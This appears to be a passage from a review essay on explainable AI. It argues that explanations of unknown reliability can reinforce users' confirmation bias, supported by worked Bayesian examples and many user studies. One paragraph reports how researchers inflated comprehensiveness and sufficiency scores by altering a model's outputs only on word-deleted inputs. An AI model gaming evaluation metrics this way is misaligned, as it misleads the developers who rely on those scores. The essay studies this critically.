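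The evidence for a decline is weak, and Schuff and colleagues call it initial. It comes from ten systems spread over several years, so each twelve-month period includes only a few, and each system had only five raters. If the later systems all scored highly, the correlation could also have fallen because the differences between them had become too small for people to notice. The score would still have become less useful for choosing between new systems, but not because teams had learned to satisfy it at the expense of quality.

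Metrics that don't rely on human expectations are open to the same problem. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Both metrics depend on the model's output for texts with words removed, which are rare in ordinary use. A developer can therefore improve the scores by changing how the model responds to those texts, while users still see the same explanations.

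## How an explanation of unknown reliability strengthens a prior belief

A developer can collect good scores and high ratings for an explanation method without learning how often it misdescribes a model. That unknown error rate is the proposed link between the lack of an agreed measure and confirmation bias. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An explanation is evidence about the model. When a heatmap fits what someone believes about the model, how far it should strengthen the belief depends on how often the method would produce such a heatmap if the belief were false.
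2. A validated metric could supply that rate, but for most methods and tasks nobody has one.
3. Readers therefore supply a rate of their own, usually without noticing.
4. The rate they supply depends on whether the heatmap agrees with them. They treat the method as reliable when it does and blame the method when it doesn't.
5. Agreeing heatmaps therefore strengthen the belief more than disagreeing ones weaken it, so the belief tends to grow stronger even if it is false.

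We can check the argument's claims about evidence with arithmetic, but its claims about readers are psychological, and the evidence for them is less direct. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the five practitioners who assumed that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations in effect assumed a very low error rate. Jurors face a similar problem with forensic evidence. *Prior beliefs about the evidentiary weight of crime scene data* reports that people have trouble telling good evidence from poor and give both similar weight.

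Even if researchers agreed on them, most existing metrics would not give the rate at which explanations mislead. Nobody can convert a deletion score of 0.4, for example, into the chance that a heatmap is misleading. To measure that rate for models that detect collapsed lungs, a researcher could train some models to rely on the lung edge and others to rely on chest drains, confirm that they do, and count how often the explanation method highlights the lung edge in each group.

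### What a heatmap should do to a doctor's belief

The figures in this example are invented. A doctor is 70% sure that a model relies on the lesion rather than on something irrelevant. The heatmap method marks the lesion 90% of the time if the model relies on it, and 60% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because the method tends to highlight any sharp edge.

In 100 cases like this, the model relies on the lesion in 70, and the heatmap marks the lesion in 63 of those. In the other 30, the model relies on something else, but the heatmap still marks the lesion in 18. So when the doctor sees a marked lesion, the chance that the model relies on it is 63 out of 81, or 78%. When the lesion is unmarked, the chance is 7 out of 19, or 37%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is still her original 70%.

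The same calculation is shorter with odds:

Odds after a match = odds before × (match rate if the belief is true / match rate if it is false)

With the true rates, a match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the doctor assumes that the method marks the lesion only 10% of the time when the model looks elsewhere, a match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

| The doctor | After a marked lesion | After an unmarked lesion | Average at the true rates | Average at the rates she assumes |
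|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows the 60% rate | 78% | 37% | 70% | 70% |
| assumes 10% and counts mismatches | 95% | 21% | 81% | 70% |
| assumes 10% and blames the method for mismatches | 95% | 70% | 91% | 87% |

The doctor who assumes 10% but counts mismatches has made a mistake, but it isn't confirmation bias. She changes her belief too much in both directions, and her confidence rises on average because the method tends to mark lesions. A sceptical doctor who began only 30% sure and made the same assumption would also become more confident, ending at 56% on average.

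This mistake can do lasting damage even if the doctor is unbiased. Suppose the model ignores the lesion, and she looks at 100 heatmaps and treats each as independent evidence. About 60 will mark the lesion. She multiplies her odds by 9 for each of those and divides them by 9 for each of the other 40, so she ends up almost certain that the model uses the lesion. If she used the true rates, she would multiply her odds by only 1.5 for a match and divide them by 4 for a mismatch, and she would soon discover that the model ignores the lesion.

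The doctor who blames the method for every mismatch shows confirmation bias. Someone who knows the true rates can predict, before she opens a heatmap, that her confidence in her belief will average 91% afterwards. The average is 87% under her own assumed rates, so even she could foresee that looking will make her more confident on average, whatever the model does.

Standard probability theory rules this out. As Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization*, it requires a person's current opinion to equal her best estimate of her future rational opinion. If she expects good evidence to leave her at 87%, she should be at 87% already. Dorst rejects this requirement and argues that some predictable shifts of opinion are rational. The doctor's reasoning is therefore unsound under the standard theory, which most work on the subject uses, but not under every theory of rational belief.

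### A model of the biased reader

The economics paper *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person similar to this doctor, who is choosing between two hypotheses that she first considers equally likely. She receives a series of signals, each with a probability θ of more than a half of pointing to the true hypothesis. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she has a probability q of misreading each signal against it as a signal for it. She doesn't know that she does this, and otherwise updates her belief perfectly.

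If the hypothesis she favours is false, she thinks supporting signals should turn up with probability 1 − θ. In fact she perceives them with probability

(1 − θ) + qθ

With θ at 0.9, Rabin and Schrag's person expects false support 10% of the time. If she misreads five in nine of the opposing signals, she perceives it 60% of the time. The gap between the expected and perceived rates is the same as in the doctor's case, but the cause is different. The doctor's heatmap method marks the lesion too readily for everyone, while Rabin and Schrag's person creates the extra false support herself by misreading signals to fit her current belief. Publishing the method's error rate would correct the doctor's estimate of how often it gives false support, but it wouldn't stop someone from misreading a heatmap.

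This bias leads directly to overconfidence, which can be severe. Suppose θ = 0.7 and q = 0.5, and a person perceives three signals for hypothesis A and then two against it. She counts one more signal for A than against it, so she is 70% sure of A. An observer who knows about her bias and the order of the signals realises that she may have misread the second and third. By Rabin and Schrag's formula, the observer should give A only a 42% chance and bet against it.

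More evidence doesn't always correct a false belief. Suppose each signal points to the truth with probability θ, and a person misreads a signal against her belief as support for it with probability q. If her belief is false, each signal seems to support it with probability (1 − θ) + qθ. When this is greater than a half, she tends to see more support than opposition, and she may become nearly certain of the false belief and never recover. With θ at 0.7, this happens once she misreads more than about 29% of opposing signals. If the bias is milder, she eventually finds the truth. A developer who checks hundreds of heatmaps is therefore not necessarily safer from this error than one who checks five.

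Confirmation bias can also make people underconfident. In the model, this tends to happen to someone who has only recently changed her mind, because she probably misread some of the evidence for her new view while she still held the old one. A developer who has just come to trust an AI system after years of doubting it may therefore trust it too little.

Rabin and Schrag, drawing on psychology, describe a mistake that people can also make with AI explanations. A teacher can reasonably interpret an unclear exam answer based on what he already thinks of the student, but he is wrong to then treat the resulting grade as new evidence of the student's ability. They call this mistake hypothesis-based filtering. A radiologist makes it too if she interprets a vague heatmap based on her belief about the model and then counts that interpretation as new support for the belief.

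They also describe an experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross in which students estimated a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some students received information suggesting that she came from a well-off family, others that she came from a poor one. Students who had not seen her answer any questions placed her at grade levels of 4.29 and 3.90, respectively. Other students with the same background information also watched a video of her answering questions with mixed success, and their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71. Because the researchers created the beliefs themselves in otherwise similar groups, the result is better evidence of bias than the death penalty experiment, where supporters and opponents may have interpreted evidence differently all along.

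This kind of bias seems to need evidence that people have to interpret. Rabin and Schrag cite research by Gideon Keren that found no such bias in simple visual perception, and they expect a teacher to misjudge an essay answer more easily than a multiple-choice one. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (2018), Agnew, Bateman and colleagues report an experiment on how clients judge financial advisers. Its results support models in which people use unclear signals to reinforce their current beliefs. A blurred heatmap leaves much more to interpret than a counterfactual explanation that an income of £45,000 would have secured a loan, although someone can still decide that the method behind the counterfactual is faulty.

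### When distrusting the method is reasonable

It may be reasonable for a doctor to trust a heatmap method less when a heatmap doesn't match what they expected. Nobody knows how reliable most explanation methods are, and their output is one of the few clues a reader has about that. Similarly, if a new thermometer shows 45°C for a child who looks healthy, a sensible parent suspects the thermometer.

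Koehler (1993) studied this kind of reaction among scientists in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. According to ersby's 2013 account, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler sent an invented study of telepathy to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about a third replied. Both groups rated the study higher when its result agreed with their views. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, found the same tendency in 94 people who had stated their beliefs before reading a research report. This preference can be reasonable even though it looks biased, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a badly run study.

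A simple model that Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* shows how a rational person should behave. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its reports are like coin flips. Suppose, again for illustration, that the doctor is 70% sure the model looks at the lesion and 50% sure that the heatmap method is reliable in this sense:

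| | Belief that the model looks at the lesion | Belief that the method is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Before the heatmap | 70% | 50% |
| After a marked lesion | 88% | 58% |
| After an unmarked lesion | 44% | 38% |

The rational doctor blames the method for the mismatch, but she also loses confidence in the model. Her belief still averages 70% over both outcomes.

People do adjust their trust in this way. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate the reliability of various sources from 0 to 10, then told them a claim each source had made, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. On average, ratings fell by 1.12 points after an unexpected claim and rose by 0.45 after an expected one. The sources were people rather than software, and the study tested the direction of the changes but not whether they were the right size.

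Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people can reasonably judge a study by its result, but thought it was a mistake to then use that judgment to strengthen the belief behind it. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show that even this can be rational when something besides the hypothesis affects the evidence.

In one example from Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob both follow the rules of probability when they update their beliefs. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime. She thinks most experts disagree with her, and that when experts are wrong, their bias distorts research. She then reads one study on each side. She has a reason to discount the opposing study, and with the probabilities chosen for the example, her belief rises to about 88%. Bob, who has the opposite views, falls from 20% to about 12%.

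Jern and colleagues then tested whether people respond to such reasons. Participants saw how common four diseases were, two in each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two conflicting test results. In one version, the first result named a common disease in the favoured class and the second named a rare disease in the other class, so a rational person would doubt the second result and become surer of their initial judgement. When the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% of people became surer in this version, compared with 22% in a version where the results gave no reason to move either way. Many participants still departed from the rational answer, and the researchers call the support for their account qualified.

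Hahn and Harris (2014) make the broadest form of the case. They cite a computer simulation by Erik Olsson in which rational agents judged one another's reliability by what they said. Some agents ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth. A rule that sometimes entrenches an error can therefore still serve people well on average. Hahn and Harris want researchers to call judgments biased only when they deviate systematically from the truth and another available procedure would be more accurate.

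The objection undermines any experiment that shows only that people prefer agreeable explanations, but it doesn't justify the doctor's staying at 70% after every mismatch. If she considers the method reliable enough to raise her confidence to 95% after a match, she can't treat it as worthless after a mismatch.

### Telling bias from reasonable distrust

The clearest sign of bias is a belief that moves the same way whatever the evidence. Jern and colleagues call this "inevitable belief reinforcement" and give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin lands on red, black or green. An experimenter could test for this by randomly choosing whether a heatmap marks the lesion, and asking people how sure they are before and after seeing it. If both kinds of heatmap make people surer on average, reasonable distrust of the heatmaps can't explain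 the increase.

Few people may be that extreme, so an experimenter should also check whether distrust lasts. In the model with reliable and unreliable sources, a doctor who sees a heatmap that leaves the lesion unmarked and then one that marks it knows that the method is unreliable, provided the AI relies on the same thing each time. She should return to 70%. A biased doctor might dismiss the first heatmap as a glitch and let the second raise her confidence to 95%.

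Reversing the order of the heatmaps gives another check. The rational doctor ends at 70% either way, while Rabin and Schrag's person can end with different beliefs, because her early signals determine which later ones she misreads. This check is less decisive because, as Jern and colleagues note, people who only approximate the correct calculation might show order effects too. They acknowledge that their own account can't produce these effects.

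People can also become overconfident by entirely ignoring a mismatch because they doubt the explanation. Someone who is 90% sure that a heatmap is wrong should still allow for the 10% chance that it is right, and those chances add up over many X-rays. Testing for this error requires models whose workings the experimenter knows, as does the comparison of accuracy that Hahn and Harris ask for.

Wan and colleagues tested the link at a European employment agency, where counsellors judged whether newly registered people had a low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. All the counsellors saw an algorithm's assessment, and those at three of the six job centres also saw the six features that had contributed most to it according to SHAP. The researchers used the counsellors' final assessments to estimate which features, such as age or receiving a particular benefit, mattered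 most to them.

The counsellors then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues compared cases in which SHAP picked out at least four of the features the counsellors themselves considered important with cases in which it picked out none. The difference in confidence between these cases was 0.28 points larger at the centres that displayed the explanations. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, and worry that a counsellor might favour one of two equally needy people because the explanation for that person matched her views.

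The result supports the claim that people read explanations through their existing beliefs. But a rational counsellor who was unsure how reliable SHAP was would also gain confidence when its explanation matched their views and lose confidence when it didn't. Counsellors' confidence did tend to fall when the explanation overlapped little with their views. Wan and colleagues measured confidence rather than accuracy, so they can't tell whether the changes were too large. They also estimated counsellors' beliefs from decisions made after seeing the algorithm's answer, which may have influenced those decisions.

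### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, people with confident beliefs should show stronger effects. Rabin and Schrag kept the chance of misreading constant for simplicity, but thought it would probably be higher for more extreme beliefs. Jern and colleagues describe studies of political issues and of the Kennedy assassination that fit this prediction. After reading arguments on both sides, people with strong beliefs moved further apart, while people with weak beliefs did not. The alternative accounts that Jern and colleagues built for such studies can't explain that difference.

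An experimenter would have to measure the effect carefully, because reasonable distrust of an explanation also looks stronger in confident people. Suppose two doctors believe that the model looks at the lesion, both have 50% trust in the explanation method, and the explanation doesn't match their belief. A doctor who was 95% sure should fall only to 86%, while her trust in the method drops to 9%. A doctor who was 70% sure should fall to 44%. The more confident doctor seems more stubborn, but both have divided their odds by three. If confirmation bias were at work, the confident doctor's odds should fall by a smaller factor, so an experimenter who compared percentage points could find bias where there is none.

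The effects should also shrink when readers see the method's error rates. A doctor who knows that the method marks the lesion 60% of the time when the model ignores it should raise her belief to 78% after a match, not 95%. She also has less excuse for dismissing a mismatch, because the rates already account for the method's errors. Unless she doubts the rates, an unmarked lesion should lower her belief to 37%. If doctors who understand the rates still stay near 70% after a mismatch, the missing metric was not the main cause of their bias.

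Even a well-validated metric would change nothing if nobody consulted it, because the argument depends on what the reader assumes when she looks at the heatmap. For the metric to help, she would need to know how often the method marks the lesion for models that ignore it, and to apply that rate whether or not she likes the heatmap.

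## Experiments on users who receive explanations

Wan and colleagues could only estimate what people believed before they saw an explanation. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, reduced this problem by testing people before, during and after they had an AI system's help. In one experiment, laypeople played an investment game, and in another, property experts priced flats.

### Laypeople in an investment game

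The 607 participants in the first experiment played as investors. In each round, they had 10 units of money to keep or invest with a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was.

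Participants first made ten decisions on their own. They then made twenty decisions about new borrowers with the help of an AI system that predicted whether each borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw coloured bars showing the LIME value of each trait. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without help. Nobody learned during the experiment how their investments had turned out.

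| Share of decisions that were right | Before | With the AI system | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

People who saw explanations made worse decisions than people who saw only predictions, and the gap remained when they no longer had the AI system. Both groups would have done better by copying the system's predictions, which were right 69.3% of the time.

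Bauer and colleagues trace the loss to the most competitive borrowers. Participants distrusted these borrowers from the start, investing with them 56.3% of the time, compared with 69.5% for other borrowers. The LIME bars then presented competitiveness as counting heavily against repayment. When the AI system nevertheless predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, people who saw the bars refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. Yet the most competitive borrowers repaid about as often as the rest (77.4% and 79.8%). Either the model overrated competitiveness, LIME misdescribed the model, or the trait mattered only in combination with others.

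Agreeableness was the trait participants had relied on most, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the prediction. Participants gave it less weight while they could see the bars, then went back to their old habit. The extra weight they had given to competitiveness and patience, where the bars matched their existing beliefs, lasted into the final stage. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of confirmation bias, because the only lasting changes were those that fit what participants already believed.

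A simpler explanation may be that people remember long bars better than short ones, whatever they believed before. The bars that matched participants' beliefs were also the long ones, and with only one clear case of conflict, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Because nearly four in five borrowers repaid, someone who invested every time would have been right more often than the AI system. Anything that made people more cautious would therefore have lowered their scores, and a long bar counting against a borrower could easily make them more cautious. The group with explanations invested with 67.4% of the repaying borrowers before it had help and 57.5% while it could see the bars. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can make decisions worse, but weaker evidence that confirmation bias was the reason.

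### Property experts and SHAP values

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Its 153 participants had worked in the German property industry for almost 14 years on average. They used sliders to state how much three features added to or took off a flat's listing price per square metre: whether it was in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether it had a balcony, and whether the district had many Green voters. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI system's predictions, or with both the predictions and each feature's SHAP value in euros. Afterwards they set the sliders again.

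Experts who saw explanations changed their stated beliefs by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those who had no help. The explanations changed what the experts believed, whether or not the new beliefs were more accurate.

To find out whether agreement mattered, Bauer and colleagues fitted a regression to the beliefs of the experts who saw explanations. Leaving out its control variables, it has this form:

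Later belief = 0.492 × earlier belief + 0.303 × SHAP value + 0.166 × SHAP value (only if it agreed with the earlier belief)

Suppose two experts start with the same belief about balconies, but one sees a SHAP value €100 higher than the other. If the explanations conflict with their belief, the regression predicts that the expert who saw the higher value will later hold a belief about €30 higher. If the explanations agree with their belief, the predicted difference is about €47, because agreement adds 0.166 to the weight on the SHAP value, bringing it to 0.469. Agreeing explanations therefore had about 50% more influence. The added weight has a standard error of 0.059, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

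Bauer and colleagues counted a belief as agreeing with the SHAP value whenever the two had the same sign. An expert who thought a balcony added €100 and saw a SHAP value of €900 counted as having her belief confirmed, despite the €800 gap. An expert who thought it subtracted €50 and saw a value of plus €50 counted as contradicted. Bauer and colleagues report that their main findings hold under a stricter definition, in which the belief also had to be closer to the SHAP value than to zero or the nearer end of the slider.

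They then divided the beliefs by how confident the experts had been in them:

| Earlier belief | Weight of a conflicting explanation | Weight of an agreeing explanation | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 0.344 | 0.451 | 0.107 (0.077) |
| Confident | 0.145 | 0.446 | 0.301 (0.094) |

The difference is statistically significant for confident beliefs but not for the others. Bauer and colleagues take this as further evidence of confirmation bias, which earlier research had found to be strongest for entrenched beliefs. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The gap between 0.301 and 0.107 is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent, less than researchers normally require. The main regression uses 708 beliefs, but each expert stated twelve, so they come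 from only about 59 people. If the standard errors don't account for this repetition, they understate the uncertainty.

The table suggests that any effect of confidence lies in how people respond to conflicting explanations. Agreeing explanations influenced confident beliefs as much as other beliefs, but conflicting ones had less than half as much effect on confident beliefs as on the others, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors on the same assumption. This comparison is tentative because nobody planned it in advance, but it is more consistent with readers dismissing unwelcome explanations than with their getting carried away by welcome ones.

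The result could also reflect reasonable distrust of the explanations. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give agreeing and conflicting explanations the same weight. That is true only if the person knows how reliable the explanations are, and these experts received no feedback from which they could have learned this. The experiment shows that agreement affected how much weight the experts gave the explanations, but it can't show that the effect was larger than it should have been.

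The last stage tested whether the experts treated the explanations as facts about the housing market. They each priced one flat, without any help, in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had linked Green voters with higher prices. For a Chemnitz flat in a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen those values estimated €3,140 on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. For a flat in a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600, though this difference was only marginally significant. The experts had applied a pattern from a model of two western cities to a city the model did not cover. This did not make their estimates measurably less accurate, but each expert priced only one flat there.

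### Is it confirmation bias if people had no belief to confirm?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, also report confirmation bias, in a set of 19 studies with 950 online participants. They tested four ways of explaining image classifiers. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to similar patches from the training images. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the model's explanation and judged whether its prediction was right:

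| Explanation | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. With Grad-CAM, they accepted wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones.

In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible species at once and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked which species the model had predicted. Even when the model was wrong, participants identified its prediction 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps often helped people identify the model's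 prediction, but didn't help them recognize when it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues call the high acceptance of wrong predictions confirmation bias. But confirmation bias, as usually defined, requires a prior belief, and the researchers had taken care to remove any. They chose birds because most people can't tell similar species apart, and they hid the species' names. Participants therefore had little basis for judging whether a prediction was right. They might have believed that AI systems are usually right, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask them about this.

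"Over-reliance" is a better name, but it still assumes that the explanations had some effect, and the experiment had no condition without them. Kim and colleagues reasoned, correctly, that participants would have had nothing to judge without names or explanations. Still, the results don't show whether the heatmaps persuaded people or whether people who are unsure tend to answer "yes".

Two further results complicate the idea that people accept whatever looks right to them. Participants' confidence in a prediction barely correlated with how well the heatmap covered the object. When Kim and colleagues repeated the second task with photographs of everyday objects, showing the names made people slightly less accurate. With Grad-CAM, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2%. The researchers suggest that a name leads people to favour heatmaps that cover the named object neatly. That would be closer to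 confirmation bias, since a name creates an expectation, but a drop of two percentage points with 50 participants per study could easily be chance.

More recent experiments include the comparison that *HIVE* lacked. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations that made all advice more persuasive would move both figures in these directions. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

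*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effects of an AI system's answer and its explanation by showing participants the answer first and then the explanation. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose after they saw the explanation, although their accuracy didn't.

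In the same experiment, the odds that people would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI system fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence they had in their own first answer. One more point of confidence would lower an even chance of switching to about 37%. It is reasonable to switch less when surer, so this result doesn't reveal a bias. It does show why an average can mislead, because unsure people can accept the same AI system's answers too often while confident people accept them too rarely.

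Other evidence suggests that people are generally reluctant to change their first choice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looks at cases in which the AI system disagreed with that choice. When the person was wrong and the system was right, people with experience of AI switched 47.1% of the time and people without it 51.0%. When the system was wrong, it misled 32.3% of the experienced group and 40.2% of the others. The experienced group was more resistant to bad advice, but also slightly more resistant to good advice.

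### Doctors who see their own judgement confirmed

Medical experts have stronger and better-founded prior beliefs than people identifying birds. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI system's estimate beside each one. As an explanation, the system displayed the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell it had identified most confidently.

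Rosbach and colleagues focused on what they call false confirmation, in which a wrong AI estimate supports a wrong human one. They selected cases in which both the expert's first and final estimates were off by more than five percentage points, then calculated how much the first estimate and the AI estimate each contributed to the final one:

| AI estimate | Weight of the expert's first estimate | Weight of the AI estimate |
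|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Further away | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts seem to have relied more on the AI system when it roughly agreed with them, but the two rows contain different kinds of cases. For the first row, Rosbach and colleagues kept only cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI estimate and the expert's final estimate all erred in the same direction. They applied no such filter to the second row. Choosing cases partly by the final estimate can change the weights even if experts treat all advice alike. It is also reasonable for experts to give less weight to an estimate far from their own, especially since this AI system made large errors on some images.

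Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images, expecting time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the experts relied on the AI system more overall, and the link between agreement and reliance weakened. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research with a similar result, in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. A rushed doctor may be more likely to over-rely on the system, accepting whatever it suggests, than to defend her first opinion.

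Every AI estimate in the pathology experiment came with an explanation, so nobody can tell whether the explanations contributed. The same problem affects some of the earlier work that Rosbach and colleagues review. In a study by Rosenbacke, doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections, and almost none changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI system agreed with it. These cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. They show how harmful shared mistakes can be, but they don't show whether the doctors were biased, because even an unbiased doctor has no obvious reason to change a diagnosis that the AI supports.

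A study by Wysocki and colleagues comes closer to testing explanations themselves. Health professionals decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients who had COVID-19. They used explanations that agreed with their first decision to justify it, but kept their beliefs when explanations contradicted them. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that explanations in the same study also helped people make sense of ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff.

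Clinicians describe much the same habit in interviews and don't regard it as a fault. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians trusted an AI tool to the extent that it matched their own clinical judgement over time. This is a sensible way to screen out a bad tool, but it also means that doctors will trust a tool least when it is correcting their mistakes.

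### Evidence that the problem is smaller

Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, reviewed 37 papers and found that explanations can make some biases worse and reduce others. Biases also shape how researchers design explanations, and they can distort the user studies that evaluate them. According to Brand's (2023) summary, the review covers 53 biases, and explanations can help by tempering people's exaggerated expectations of an algorithm before they use it. Bertrand and colleagues prefer to treat many of the biases as mental shortcuts, because they don't always lead to errors. The count reflects how many problems researchers have looked for, but gives little indication of how large any of them is.

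Reviews of medical studies report fairly positive results for explanations. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions reported better diagnostic performance, and four found no significant change in accuracy. In one study, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that provided both predictions and explanations, so the predictions may account for some of the gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* identifies 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI system's competence. Three of these also linked reliance on the system to over-reliance, automation bias (following automated advice without checking it) or confirmation bias, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were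 short of time.

These results count against the claim that explanations generally harm decisions, but they don't rule out confirmation bias. If an AI system and doctors are both usually right, explanations that strengthen agreement between them will improve average accuracy, even if those explanations also make shared errors harder to catch.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues pose a more specific challenge in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They tested whether first impressions of an AI system affect how people respond to its later explanations. If people behave like the biased person in Rabin and Schrag's model, those who first see the system at its best should be slower to notice its mistakes.

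Pesenti and colleagues told participants that an AI system, which was in fact fictitious, was looking for faces in blurred photographs. A blue box marked the area that had supposedly led the system to detect a face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and the box was in the correct place on 60% of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%.

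Whether participants saw mostly right or mostly wrong boxes first made little difference. The effect was clearest on hard images with wrongly placed boxes, where the overlap between the system's box and the participant's averaged 0.24 in the group that had seen mostly right boxes first and 0.19 in the other group. The groups didn't differ in how accurate or trustworthy they thought the system was. In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions, separated by a fake update to the model. The quality of the boxes in the first session had no significant effect on participants' agreement with the model in the second.

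Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to letting people correct a model through its explanations. Honeycutt and colleagues found no order effects in 2020, but in 2021 Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw an AI system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes. The experiments by Pesenti and colleagues are larger than these earlier ones and closer to how people would actually correct a model.

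Although the photographs were blurred, participants could usually find the face themselves, and they knew that a good box should enclose it. People can evidently correct explanations when they can see the right answer, even if they began with a good impression of the model. This task is less like reading a heatmap over a chest X-ray, because a radiologist who doesn't know what the model relied on has no right answer to compare the heatmap with.

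### Experiments that varied the quality of explanations

The proposed link between missing metrics and confirmation bias concerns explanations of unknown quality. An experiment can test this link directly only if the researcher knows how good the explanations are and varies their quality. Otherwise, the researcher can easily confuse the effects of a bad explanation with those of a biased reader. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) distinguish failures that come from the system, such as an explanation that misdescribes the model, from failures that come from what users infer. They warn that the two can overlap, so that developers can't tell what went wrong, and recommend first checking whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

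Bauer and colleagues did not vary the quality of their LIME or SHAP values. Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation but did not control how accurately each described its model. The placebo experiments compared useful explanations with empty ones, not inaccurate ones.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled accuracy exactly. Their 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted section and predicted whether an AI system would label each curve A or B. The label depended on a small peak or valley, which the researchers had hidden among random bumps of similar size. There was no real AI system, so the researchers knew precisely what a correct explanation would highlight. One group saw highlighting in exactly the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak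 or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then took a test on 20 more without it:

| Correctness of the explanations | Average accuracy on the test | People who could name the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People given explanations that were 70% correct did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and reducing correctness further had no measurable effect. The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, many people never learned to predict the labels. In a task like this, a metric could detect a real difference between explanations that were 55% and 70% correct, but that difference wouldn't matter to users.

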